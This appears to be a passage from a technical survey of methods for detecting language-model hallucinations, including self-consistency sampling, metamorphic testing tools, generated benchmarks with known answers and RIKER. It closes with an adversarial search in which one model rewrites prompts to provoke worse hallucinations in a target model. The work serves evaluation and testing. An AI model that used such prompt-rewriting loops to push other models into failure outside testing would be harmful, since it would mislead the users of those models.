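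A developer who knew the checker's recall for each type of error could estimate the real number of errors of that type by dividing the number detected by the recall. The checker would have to label each error by type, which the masked-word method doesn't do. The estimate would also be unreliable when recall is low. At 15.8% recall, the checker would detect about two of B's 12 contradictions on average, and detecting one more or one fewer would change the estimate by about six.

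## Testing a model against its own answers

If a model gives two incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and a reader can tell this without knowing the right answer. Several methods use this to look for hallucinations without human labels. Most compare the model's outputs with one another rather than with the source text, so they can find a misreading only if it makes the outputs disagree.

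### Repeating the question

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced a prominent method of this kind, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* explains that SelfCheckGPT sends the model the same query several times and checks whether the new responses support the original one. The less they support it, the higher the hallucination score. The method needs only the text of the responses, so it works with commercial models whose internal probabilities aren't available.

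Suppose the clinic's chatbot receives the notice with the question "Who supported the move?" and answers "Dr Osei". SelfCheckGPT collects ten more answers. Six name Dr Patel and four name Dr Osei. If the score is simply the share of new answers that don't support the original, it is 0.6, and a cut-off of 0.5 would flag the original answer.

Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers disagree with each other. A program first groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other, so "Dr Patel" and "It was Dr Patel who supported it" belong to the same group. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

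H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If ten answers split six to four between two meanings, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It would be 2.30 nats if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they all had the same meaning.

The formula doesn't depend on which group of answers is right. Six answers for Dr Osei and four for Dr Patel also give 0.67. Asking the model to name either of the two doctors might give the same score, although every answer would be correct.

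A stable misreading is a worse problem. If the model answers "Dr Osei" ten times, the entropy is 0, exactly as if it had answered "Dr Patel" ten times. Suppose that the model can give only these two answers, that it gives the wrong one with probability p, and that the samples are independent. The chance that ten samples include both answers is

1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰

This is 99.8% when p is 0.5, 65% when p is 0.9 and only 10% when p is 0.99. Repeated sampling therefore works well on errors that a model makes about half the time and badly on errors that it nearly always makes.

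*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* gives an example in which a model stated that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, a popular myth. The new samples mostly repeated the myth, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a score of only 0.2. Repetition is even more likely when the developer sets the model to choose the most probable token at each step.

Errors that contradict a source text could either repeat across samples or vary between them. If a model places a clinic in Leeds because its training data did, even though the source says otherwise, it may well do so in every sample. Its answers seem more likely to vary when it loses track of who did what in a two-hundred-page contract.

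### Relations between answers

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output passes a test. Benchmarks often use reference answers, but a company that builds a chatbot on its private documents rarely has any. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that language models make this "oracle problem" worse. A request can have several acceptable answers, people may disagree about which ones are correct, and a thorough test could need labels for millions of inputs.

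In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing as a way around the problem. A tester who doesn't know the correct output may still know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. In Terragni's example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for a number and its negative.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the usual definition. For a program f and two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a metamorphic relation is an implication

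Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. For the squaring program, Rᵢ is x₂ = −x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). A test fails if the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy Rₒ. A language model's input consists of a text and an instruction. Cho and colleagues change only the text, so that a different answer can't come from a reworded instruction.

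Two relations apply to the question "Who supported the move?" If a program swaps the doctors' names in the notice, the answer must change to the other doctor. If it reorders the clauses to read "Dr Patel supported the move and Dr Osei opposed it", the answer must stay the same. The table shows how three faulty models would respond.

| Version of the notice | Correct answer | Model that names the first doctor mentioned | Model that always answers "Osei" | Model that confuses "supported" with "opposed" |
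|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patel | Osei | Osei | Osei |
| Names exchanged | Osei | Patel | Osei | Patel |
| Clauses reordered | Patel | Patel | Osei | Osei |
| Result of exchanging | | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Result of reordering | | Fails | Passes | Passes |

All three models wrongly answer "Dr Osei" to the original notice. When a tester swaps the names, the model that names the first doctor changes its answer from Osei to Patel, as the relation requires, so this test misses the error. Reordering the clauses reveals the error, because the model's answer changes when it should stay the same. The model that always answers "Osei" fails the name swap but passes the reordering. A tester who uses both relations would therefore catch both models.

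A metamorphic relation can catch an error only if the error breaks the relation. The model that confuses the two verbs passes both tests while giving the wrong answer every time. In each version of the notice, it identifies whoever opposed the move as the supporter, so its answers have the same relation to each other as correct answers would.

### LLMORPH

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers for metamorphic relations used on language tasks and found 44 that defined them explicitly. Those 44 papers contained 191 different relations for 24 tasks, including 14 for answering questions from a supplied text and 17 for summarising. Many would suit the clinic notice. For example, reversing the order of its sentences or adding an irrelevant one shouldn't change the model's answer about who supported the move.

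Most of the relations require the answer to stay the same. These test whether a model is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. Others require the answer to change but don't specify the new answer. Exchanging two names is a stricter test because the old answer determines what the new one should be.

Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the relations in a tool called LLMORPH. The tool uses ordinary code to make simple changes, such as adding spaces or typing mistakes, and prompts a language model to make harder ones, such as paraphrasing. It then runs the model under test on the original and the altered text, and compares the answers.

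In one test described in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), GPT-4o received a sentence stating that glaciers form in an area known as a cirque, and a question about which geological features glaciers form. The prompt included instructions to use only the supplied information and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original input and "cirque" after LLMORPH added random spaces to it.

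The change violates the relation. The paper counts "cirque" as the error on the grounds that glaciers don't form cirques, but glaciers do carve them. The answer is still unfaithful, because the supplied sentence describes only where glaciers form. LLMORPH found an unsupported addition without a label for the question.

The main experiment covered four tasks: answering questions from a supplied text, deciding whether one sentence entails another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. Cho and colleagues took 1,000 items for each task and ran about 560,000 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 70B and 21% for Hermes 2, an open model. Violation rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%.

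Of the implemented relations, shuffling sentences is the closest to reordering the clauses of the clinic notice. It produced violations in 14% of tests on questions and relationships. Some of these may be false alarms, because shuffling can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. If "She opposed the move" comes before any mention of Dr Osei, a model has good reason to change its answer.

Somewhat newer models show similar instability. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, reports results from another testing tool, PromptOps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes changed their answers to yes-or-no questions after small edits to the input, in some settings more than 30% of the time.

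### False alarms

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of the violations by hand to find out how many were real faults, dividing the sample among three people. The paper gives the sample's size as both 937 and 967. About 62% of the sampled violations were real faults. The sample had equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% is an average over combinations and may differ from the share among all violations. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

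The most common cause was a change to the text that altered its meaning too much or too little. In a question about Chile, the program misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which a model could hardly be expected to recognise. Hermes 2 also wrote the more complex changes, such as paraphrases, although it was one of the models under test.

Zheng and colleagues point out that even in a fluent paraphrase, subtle differences in wording can change the right answer. Suppose a program rewrites the notice so that Dr Osei "had doubts about" the move. Asked who opposed it, a model might correctly name her for the original notice and nobody for the paraphrase. A tester can accept such differences and miss some real errors, or insist on identical answers and get more false alarms.

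Comparing answers caused other mistakes. LLMORPH treats two free-text answers as a match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from failing to match "unknown" with another phrase that meant the same thing. When the task was to name a relationship, "son" and "successor" could both correctly describe Charles II's relationship to Charles I.

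Comparing answers this way has the same weakness as the similarity checkers. LLMORPH might pass a model that changed its answer from "Dr Osei opposed the move" to "Dr Osei supported the move", because the two sentences have similar embeddings.

Randomness is another source of violations, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs. Cho and colleagues reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that randomness isn't a major concern, even though the other 38% failed in five or fewer. Zheng and colleagues recommend running every test several times and checking whether the violation rate is statistically significant.

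### Which answer is wrong?

If the relation is valid, a violation shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. The model that names the first doctor mentioned is wrong about the original notice and right about the reordered one. Without a reference answer, a tester sees only that the two answers differ.

This matters if a developer wants to use metamorphic relations to check the answers that users see. Cho and colleagues used datasets with known answers, so they could check, for each violation, whether the model's answer to the original text was correct. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their figures, show how often the tests flagged wrong and right answers.

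| Task | All tests with a violation, % | Violations when the original answer was wrong, % | Violations when the original answer was right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Judging entailment | 17 | 21 | 18 |
| Rating how positive a text is | 25 | 28 | 27 |
| Naming a relationship | 32 | 34 | 31 |

The tests flagged wrong answers hardly more often than right ones. On questions about a supplied text, the task most like the clinic chatbot's, a violation gave almost no information about whether the original answer was correct. Some relations may detect errors better than this average, which covers everything from typing mistakes to paraphrases. The program also matched free-text answers to the known ones automatically, so it may have counted some right answers as wrong. Even so, the results give little support for using violations to warn a user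 about a particular answer.

Cho and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same comparison. In about 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which suggests a fault in the answer to the altered text. Testing only on labelled originals would miss these faults. But in another 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong and the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on both texts.

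Metamorphic relations are therefore better suited to testing a model than to checking its individual answers. Terragni recommends running a fixed set of them whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for a rise in the failure rate. False alarms do less harm in this use, because many of them will recur in each run. But a developer can't tell from a higher rate whether the cause is the prompt, which is easy to change, or the model's parameters, which often aren't.

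### MetaRAG

Some metamorphic methods do use the source text. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) is designed to detect when a retrieval-augmented chatbot's answer conflicts with or disregards the retrieved passages. It rewrites the answer and compares the rewritten claims with those passages. Sok and colleagues call such errors extrinsic, though in older terminology contradicting a supplied text is an intrinsic error.

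MetaRAG works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A language model writes variants of each claim. Some replace words with synonyms, and others use antonyms or negations to reverse the meaning.
3. A verifier, which is also a language model, compares each variant with the retrieved text and answers "Yes" if the text entails it, "No" if the text contradicts it, or "Not sure".
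4. A program converts the verdicts into penalties. It averages the penalties for each claim and uses the highest average as the score for the whole answer.

If a claim is faithful, the text should entail its synonym variants and contradict its antonym variants. A "Yes" for a synonym or a "No" for an antonym therefore carries no penalty. The opposite verdict costs 1 point and "Not sure" costs 0.5. With N variants of each kind, the score of claim i is

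Sᵢ = (total penalties for synonyms + total penalties for antonyms) / 2N

The table applies this to three claims about the clinic, with one variant of each kind and a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Synonym variant | Antonym variant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr Patel supported the move." | "Dr Patel backed the move." Yes: 0 | "Dr Patel opposed the move." No: 0 | 0 |
| "Dr Osei supported the move." | "Dr Osei backed the move." No: 1 | "Dr Osei opposed the move." Yes: 1 | 1 |
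| "The York site has twelve nurses." | "A dozen nurses work at the York site." Not sure: 0.5 | "The York site doesn't have twelve nurses." Not sure: 0.5 | 0.5 |

In principle, then, MetaRAG scores contradictions higher than unsupported additions, while the masked-word checker does the reverse. Sok and colleagues give two invented examples that fit MetaRAG's expected ordering. A chatbot's claim that ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, which the retrieved text contradicts, scores 0.92. A claim that a country automatically protects LGBTQ+ refugees, for which the text has no evidence, scores 0.5.

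The usual threshold is also 0.5, so an unsupported addition falls exactly on the boundary. The paper describes the rule in one place as flagging scores above the threshold and in another as flagging scores at or above it. Under the first version, MetaRAG would not flag the twelve nurses. Sok and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.3 for sensitive subjects such as pregnancy and asylum, where both versions would then flag a score of 0.5, but they haven't tested it.

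Using the highest score instead of the average keeps many good claims from hiding a bad one. If an answer makes nine faithful claims and also wrongly states that Dr Osei supported the move, the average is 0.1, while the highest score is 1. But a single mistake by the verifier can give a long, accurate answer a bad score.

Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on a chatbot that answers questions from 23 internal company documents. People compared 67 of its responses with the retrieved text and labelled 31 as hallucinated. The researchers then tried 26 configurations, which differed in the number of variants and the models used at each step. The configuration with the highest F1, 0.94, used four models together as the verifier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

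The results table lists that configuration with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.89 in one place, and with the figures reversed in another. The reversed figures are probably correct, since the configuration averaged 0.99 for recall and 0.85 for precision in five repeat runs. If so, it found all 31 hallucinated responses in the original run and wrongly flagged 4 of the 36 good ones. Its F1 averaged 0.91 over the repeats, compared with 0.94 for another configuration.

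These are good scores, since flagging every response would have achieved an F1 of only 0.63. But 67 responses is a small sample, and choosing the best of 26 configurations on the same data makes the result look better than it would on new data. The labels also apply to whole responses and don't distinguish contradictions from additions, so the experiment doesn't show whether MetaRAG finds contradictions more easily.

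The paper also doesn't compare MetaRAG with a simpler checker that skips the variants and asks the same verifier whether the text supports each original claim. With two variants of each kind, MetaRAG needs four verdicts per claim, or 40 for an answer with ten claims, and a verifier made up of four models multiplies the work again. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the variants and how much from the verifier.

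The variants offer some protection against a biased verifier. A verifier that answered "No" to everything would penalise the synonyms but not the antonyms, so every claim would score 0.5 and a faithful claim would never reach 1. This would reduce the effect of the bias towards "False" that Song and colleagues found, but it wouldn't restore the lost accuracy.

They offer much less protection against a verifier that misreads the text. If it takes the notice to mean that Dr Osei supported the move, it will accept that she "backed" the move and reject that she "opposed" it. Both verdicts are wrong but consistent, so the false claim scores 0. Using verifiers from different companies should help if the models make different mistakes, but they may all misread the same ambiguous clause.

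### Errors about the world

Most of the hallucination detectors that Zheng and colleagues describe check facts about the world. According to the survey, factual errors are more harmful than failures of faithfulness, as Zhang and colleagues also hold, and more common in practice. MetaRAG adapts one of these detectors, MetaQA, which *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* introduced.

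MetaQA also creates synonym and antonym variants of an answer and uses the same penalties, but the model judges each variant from its own knowledge, with no source text. In the brain example, the model kept repeating the 10% claim when it was asked the original question for SelfCheckGPT, but it rejected the reworded versions in MetaQA, which gave the answer a score of 0.75. A model can thus repeat a myth reliably and still reject it when asked whether it is true.

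The test used 1,582 questions from three datasets, including a version of TruthfulQA with 238 updated entries. The table gives average results for GPT-4o, which judged its own answers.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |

MetaQA found more errors than SelfCheckGPT but still missed about half of them. The gap was similar for Mistral 7B, where MetaQA had an F1 of 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT had 0.205. With GPT-3.5, MetaQA used about 16 times as many tokens as just answering the question, and SelfCheckGPT used about 18 times as many.

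Writing the variants introduces errors. One "opposite" of the claim about the brain stated that 90% of it typically goes unused, which is the same claim reworded. A model that accepts such a variant is penalized for accepting an opposite, even though it has been consistent. The MetaQA paper reports several double negatives of this kind.

DrHall, another detector of factual errors, changes how the model reaches an answer. According to Zheng and colleagues, it has six basic relations and three combined ones. It can ask the model to reason step by step, put the question in several languages, or add outside knowledge. A correct answer should stay the same despite these changes, while a hallucinated one is more likely to vary. DrHall then takes a vote among the answers, which lets it correct errors as well as detect them.

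Neither method, as published, would help much with the clinic notice. The notice is a model's only source of information about Dr Osei, so without it MetaQA's verifier would have to guess or answer "Not sure". DrHall's approach would be easier to adapt, because a program could supply the notice and ask about it in English, French and Spanish. The vote would correct a misreading that occurred in only one language, but it would confirm a misreading that most of the answers shared.

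### Database queries

Metamorphic testing can also detect some departures from the user's request. *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A query can run without an error message and still answer a different question from the user's, and people who can't read SQL can't easily notice.

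Suppose a receptionist asks for all patients with appointments in May, and the model writes a query that leaves out the month. The query returns a plausible-looking list of every patient with an appointment. This is an input-conflicting error because the query ignores a condition in the request.

Lin and colleagues' system, MRSQLGen, rewrites the request using rules based on common types of mistake. The model writes a query for each version, and the system runs them all. Each rule specifies how the results should compare; for example, they may have to be identical, or one may have to contain the other. The system combines the comparisons by majority vote to decide whether the original query was wrong.

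For the receptionist's request, a suitable rewrite would ask for patients with appointments in May or June. The new list must include everyone on the May list. If the model left the month out of the original query but correctly limited the new one to May and June, the supposed May list would include patients with appointments in other months, such as October. Those patients would be missing from the new list, so the comparison would expose the error.

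A program can compare two lists of patients exactly, without deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. This removes one of the main causes of LLMORPH's false alarms, though rewriting the request can still accidentally change its meaning. Lin and colleagues tested MRSQLGen on two standard sets of database questions with five models, including GPT-4o, and report higher precision and recall than existing methods.

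SQLHD, which Zheng and colleagues also describe, checks for queries that refer to tables or columns the database doesn't have. The model normally receives a description of the database with the question, so such a query conflicts with its input. These mistakes are easier to notice than a missing month because the query will usually fail to run.

The test can still miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model leaves out the month whenever it writes a query, the request for May and the request for May or June both return the complete list of patients. The second list still includes everyone on the first, so the test passes. To catch the error, the tester needs to know who has an appointment in May. *Drowzee* also relies on knowing the correct answers to its questions about the world, which it derives using logic.

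## Generating tests whose answers are known in advance

Test designers can make sure they know the right answers by starting with a list of facts and having a program write a document from it. The program can then take the answer to each question from the list. This is cheaper than the usual method of paying people to list the facts in an existing document.

### From a table to a verdict

Suppose a program draws names and dates at random and fills in this table.

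| Clinic | Opened | Lead doctor |
|---|---|---|
| York | March 2024 | Dr Patel |
| Hull | June 2023 | Dr Osei |
| Selby | January 2025 | Dr Patel |

It turns each row into a sentence, choosing between two templates:

> The York clinic opened in March 2024 under Dr Patel. Dr Osei has led the Hull clinic since it opened in June 2023. The Selby clinic opened in January 2025 under Dr Patel.

The model under test receives only this text and the questions. The program works out the expected answers from the table.

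| Question | How the program finds the answer | Expected answer | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the Hull clinic? | Looks up the row | Dr Osei | "Dr Patel" | Contradiction |
| Which of the three opened first? | Sorts the dates | Hull | "York" | Contradiction |
| How many of them does Dr Patel lead? | Counts the rows | 2 | "Two" | Correct |
| When did the Hull clinic open? | Looks up the row | June 2023 | "The text doesn't say" | Contradiction |
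| When did the Ripon clinic open? | Finds no row | Not stated | "May 2022" | Unsupported addition |

The program converts both answers to a standard form, so that "Two" matches 2, and checks whether they are the same. Whether the text contains the fact is also known in advance, so the program can distinguish a contradiction from an unsupported addition without an annotator or an LLM judge. The table is also a complete list of source facts. Santillana had to take such a list from motor-racing data.

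This works because the answers are short. If the model wrote a free-form summary of the three clinics, another program would first have to split it into claims, and that program could make mistakes.

### Drowzee's derived facts

*Drowzee* applies the same idea to facts about the world. It stores each fact as a relation between two things, such as located_in(Kyoto, Japan). Its 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 people, places and other entities come from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The system then uses Prolog, a logic programming language, to derive new facts with five kinds of rule.

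| Rule | Known facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Kyoto is in Japan. | "Kyoto isn't in Japan" is false. |
| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is a different person from Haruki Uemura. | Haruki Uemura is a different person from Haruki Murakami. |
| Inverse | Richard Brautigan influenced Murakami. | Murakami was influenced by Brautigan. |
| Transitivity | Murakami is in Kyoto, and Kyoto is in Japan. | Murakami is in Japan. |
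| Composition | Dmitry Karbyshev and Louis Bernacchi each served in the First World War. | They took part in the same war. |

Templates turn the derived facts into questions that a model can answer with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The 2024 test has 7,200 questions in nine subject areas.

A model can easily get a yes-or-no question right for the wrong reasons. Llama 2 7B correctly answered that Karbyshev (1880–1945), a Russian general, and Bernacchi, an Australian physicist, had taken part in the same war. But it gave Karbyshev's birth year as 1960 and concluded that he was alive during the Second World War.

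Drowzee therefore asks the model to list the facts behind its answer and compares them with the facts behind the derivation. A program extracts the relations from the model's explanation. If R is the set of relations in the explanation and D is the set in the derivation, their similarity is

J = |R ∩ D| / |R ∪ D|

The program divides the number of relations in both sets by the number in either. It also calculates the same ratio for the people, places and things mentioned. If either ratio is below 0.8, the response counts as a hallucination.

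As published, this rule is very strict. If a derivation uses two relations and the model lists both plus a third that is true but unnecessary, the ratio is 2/3 and the response fails. The rule is lenient toward refusals, which count as correct.

With this threshold, the program correctly classified all 270 responses the team checked. To estimate its accuracy on new responses, the team used Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of another success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With n = 270, this is 271/272, or 99.6%. The estimate is probably too high, because the team used the same 270 responses to choose the threshold.

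Of the six models tested in 2024, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 24.7%. GPT-3.5's rate was 42.1%, and the highest was 59.8%. The team attributed about half of the hallucinations to faulty inference and about 40% to wrong facts.

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, the extended version from 2025, adds three models and a set of questions about time. GPT-4o had a rate of 28.1% on the original questions. One of the new questions is whether the television series *Ben 10* was on air at some point between one and three years after 2000. If an event lasts from year a to year b, the answer to "Was it happening at some point between i and j years after year t?" is yes exactly when

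a − j ≤ t ≤ b − i

*Ben 10* ran from 2005 to 2008, so the answer is yes for any t from 2002 to 2007 and no for 2000. Claude 3.5 gave the correct dates for the series, then wrote that they clearly fell between 2001 and 2003. The models' hallucination rates on questions about time ranged from 16.7% to 39.2%.

### Why Drowzee tests facts about the world

The Drowzee team concentrated on fact-conflicting errors because they considered these more likely to mislead users with serious consequences, and because they found no suitable tools or answer sets for testing them automatically. They also thought other types were easier to check. According to *Drowzee*, input-conflicting and context-conflicting errors "can be identified through checks for semantic consistency", while fact-conflicting errors require outside sources. The 2025 version weakens the claim slightly, to "can often be identified".

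Having the source text gives a checker an advantage, and the model that Xu and colleagues trained labeled contradictions of the input correctly more often than factual errors. But a checker can still compare the text badly, as the masked-word method did. Drowzee uses similarity scores to decide whether two relations match, and these can treat "supported" and "opposed" as close in meaning, so an adaptation of Drowzee to the clinic notice might accept the reversed opinion. Both papers make the claim about easier checking in their introductions, without measuring how well such checks work.

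Even if the claim is right, it is a poor reason to leave out input-conflicting errors. Answers that are easy to verify make a test cheaper and more reliable. A generator that supplies its own text doesn't depend on Wikipedia being complete or up to date. The harm an error does also depends on the setting. A wrong appointment date can harm a patient just as much whether the model misread the appointment system or misremembered a fact.

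### Putting the facts in the prompt

Drowzee's rules would also work on facts from a supplied text. Prolog could derive from the clinic table that Hull opened before York and York before Selby, and therefore that Hull opened before Selby. But Drowzee instructs models to use their own knowledge, so the prompt would need to include the text and tell the model to rely on it instead.

The scoring of refusals would also have to change, because "I don't know" is an honest answer from a model that has never heard of Louis Bernacchi but an error when the input contains the answer.

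A test based on a source text also needs "not stated" as a third possible answer, besides "yes" and "no". In the 2025 version, the negation rule can derive that something is false because the database doesn't contain it. This is risky even for facts about the world, since Wikidata has gaps, and it would often be wrong for a source text. For example, the clinic notice doesn't mention nurses, so the rule would give "no" for "Does the York site have twelve nurses?", but the right answer is "not stated".

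In one small experiment, the Drowzee team gave GPT-3.5 a prompt listing wildfires and related events from 2023, with places but almost no dates, and asked whether the North African fires were the earliest. The model said yes, because those fires were listed first. The team counted this as an error about the world. Judged against the prompt, it is an unsupported addition, because the list doesn't show which fires were earliest.

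### Replacing a name the model knows

Entity substitution changes an existing text instead of generating a new one. A program takes a passage about a well-known fact, such as Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin, and replaces Fleming's name with Marie Curie's. The test question is who discovered penicillin according to the passage, and the expected answer is Marie Curie. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with introducing such conflicts with known facts in 2021 to make unfaithful answers more likely.

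The particular wrong answer indicates what caused the error. "Alexander Fleming" suggests that the model relied on its memory instead of the passage, while "Louis Pasteur" would need another explanation.

To check that such a test is valid, a researcher can first ask the question without the passage. If the model doesn't name Fleming, there is no conflict to test. The program also has to replace every mention of Fleming, or the model might copy his name from later in the passage, as may have happened in the experiment on harmful factuality hallucination.

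Like FaithEval's counterfactual questions, these tests don't measure how often a model misreads a document that agrees with what it learned in training or covers something it hasn't learned.

### RIKER's simulated documents

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, a benchmark that tests how well models read business documents. It uses invented facts so that a model's memory can neither help nor interfere. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI.

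The program first fills a database with invented people, properties and companies, and the relations between them. It then generates leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations from templates that vary in tone, order and standard wording, without using a language model. The documents all draw on the same pool of names, so an agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report about it and in a staff evaluation. The shared names make it meaningful to ask questions that span documents, such as which manager wrote the most evaluations.

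| Type of question | Example | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| One document | What is the monthly rent in this lease? | 50% |
| Several documents | How many leases does this lessor have? | 40% |
| Missing information | What is the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause? | 10% |

The questions about missing information also cover people and companies that appear in none of the documents. Each question specifies the format of the answer, and a program compares the answer, which is a name, number or list, with the database.

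Models received all the documents at once, with 110 in the 32,000-token version, 369 in the 128,000-token version and 637 in the 200,000-token version. Roig tested 33 models at the shortest length, 24 at the middle one and 11 at the longest, running each test eight times. All were open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't cover GPT, Claude or Gemini. The table gives the results for five models, in per cent. "Invented" is the share of questions about missing information that the model answered anyway.

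| Model | One document: 32K | 128K | 200K | Several documents: 32K | 128K | 200K | Invented: 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 80.8 | 59.6 | 40.9 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2 | 92.3 | 83.5 | 95.5 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 61.3 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6 | 83.4 | 75.5 | 87.5 | 51.9 | 46.9 | 28.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
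| GLM-4.6 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 19.6 | 10.2 | 22.9 | 78.6 |

Most of these models could still find a single fact among hundreds of documents. They did much worse when they had to combine facts, and even the best answered only 60% of those questions correctly at 200,000 tokens. GLM-4.6's scores collapsed on every measure at that length. Roig's text reports lower overall scores for GLM-4.6 than the tables do, but both show the collapse.

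The "invented" rates at 32,000 tokens come from only about 11 different questions, each asked eight times. Roig suspects this explains the surprisingly high 40.9% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

RIKER comes close to reporting contradictions separately. If a lease sets the rent at $2,400 and the model answers $2,600, the answer contradicts the lease. But some of the one-document questions concern optional clauses, so a model can also invent a term, such as a pet deposit, that the lease doesn't include. A program could use the database to separate the two kinds of error, but Roig's scores combine them.

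Roig leaves questions that span several documents out of the hallucination scores, because a wrong total can come from a missed document, bad arithmetic or a response that never ends. Still, a model that reports four leases when the documents show five has contradicted its input, whatever the cause. Qwen3-Next-80B got 40% of these questions wrong at 200,000 tokens. About 13% of its responses reached the output limit before finishing, so at least about 27% were finished but incorrect. How common contradictions of the input appear can therefore depend on whether the test requires the model to combine facts.

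Roig also ran a larger test of how ten models handle missing information, with 150 questions whose answers were in the documents and 150 whose answers weren't. DeepSeek V3.1 got 95.1% of the first group right but invented answers to 17.3% of the second. GLM-4.5 got 96.7% right and invented answers to 2.1%. Two models with similar reading scores can therefore differ greatly in how much they invent. But across all ten, models that were better at finding facts also tended to invent less, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two rankings. The full results therefore don't support Roig's conclusion, drawn from such cases, that skill at finding facts doesn't predict resistance to inventing them.

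To check that the results didn't depend on one set of documents, Roig generated three more sets at 128,000 tokens and ran four models on them. The two best models' scores varied by about 1.5 percentage points, and the weakest model's by 6.1. DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5 switched ranks between sets, so a gap of a point or two isn't enough to rank models. Hardware also affected the results, as two Llama 4 models produced usable output on only one of the three types Roig tried.

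### Searching for prompts that make a model fail

RIKER draws its facts at random, regardless of which model it is testing. Lee and colleagues instead use three language models to search for prompts on which a particular model fails, starting from an ordinary question and its source text.

1. The target, which is the model under test, answers the prompt.
2. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for severity of hallucination and explains the score.
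3. An editor reads the answer, score and explanation, then rewrites the prompt to provoke a worse hallucination.
4. The cycle repeats, with at most five rewrites for open models and ten for closed ones. The search keeps the rewritten prompt that led to the highest score.

After the first rewrite, the target also receives the judge's comments and an instruction to hallucinate less, which makes the search harder. When Lee and colleagues withheld the comments from the target, the method succeeded in 96% to 98% of attempts.

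In the main experiment, Mistral 7B was both target and editor, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The 500 starting prompts came from seven datasets, including RAGTruth, and covered ten topics. Lee and colleagues ran two searches on each prompt, one for "extrinsic" errors, meaning unsupported additions, and one for "intrinsic" errors. The average score rose from 25 to 82 for extrinsic errors and from 29 to 79 for intrinsic ones.

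Lee and colleagues define their "intrinsic" category as errors of interpretation or reasoning within the task, which isn't the same as contradiction. One of their examples is a response that adds a cooking temperature for potatoes when the source gives none, which would usually be called an unsupported addition. The scores therefore don't show how easily the search provokes contradictions.

A rewrite can also make the task unfair. Many of the edits cut the source text or removed an instruction to stay within it. In one rewritten prompt, the user asks the model to summarize a news story and "add any relevant details that you think are important". A model that adds details from memory is arguably doing what the user asked.

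To check for this problem, Lee and colleagues had an expert review 50 of the final prompts. The expert found that 43 could still be answered from the source, but only 35 were both answerable and free of requests for outside information. A stricter, partly automated check passed 219 prompts, and 89 of the responses to them (41%) contained an unsupported claim, compared with 58% of all 1,000 final responses. Unfair prompts therefore explain some of the failures, but responses to fair prompts often contain unsupported claims too.

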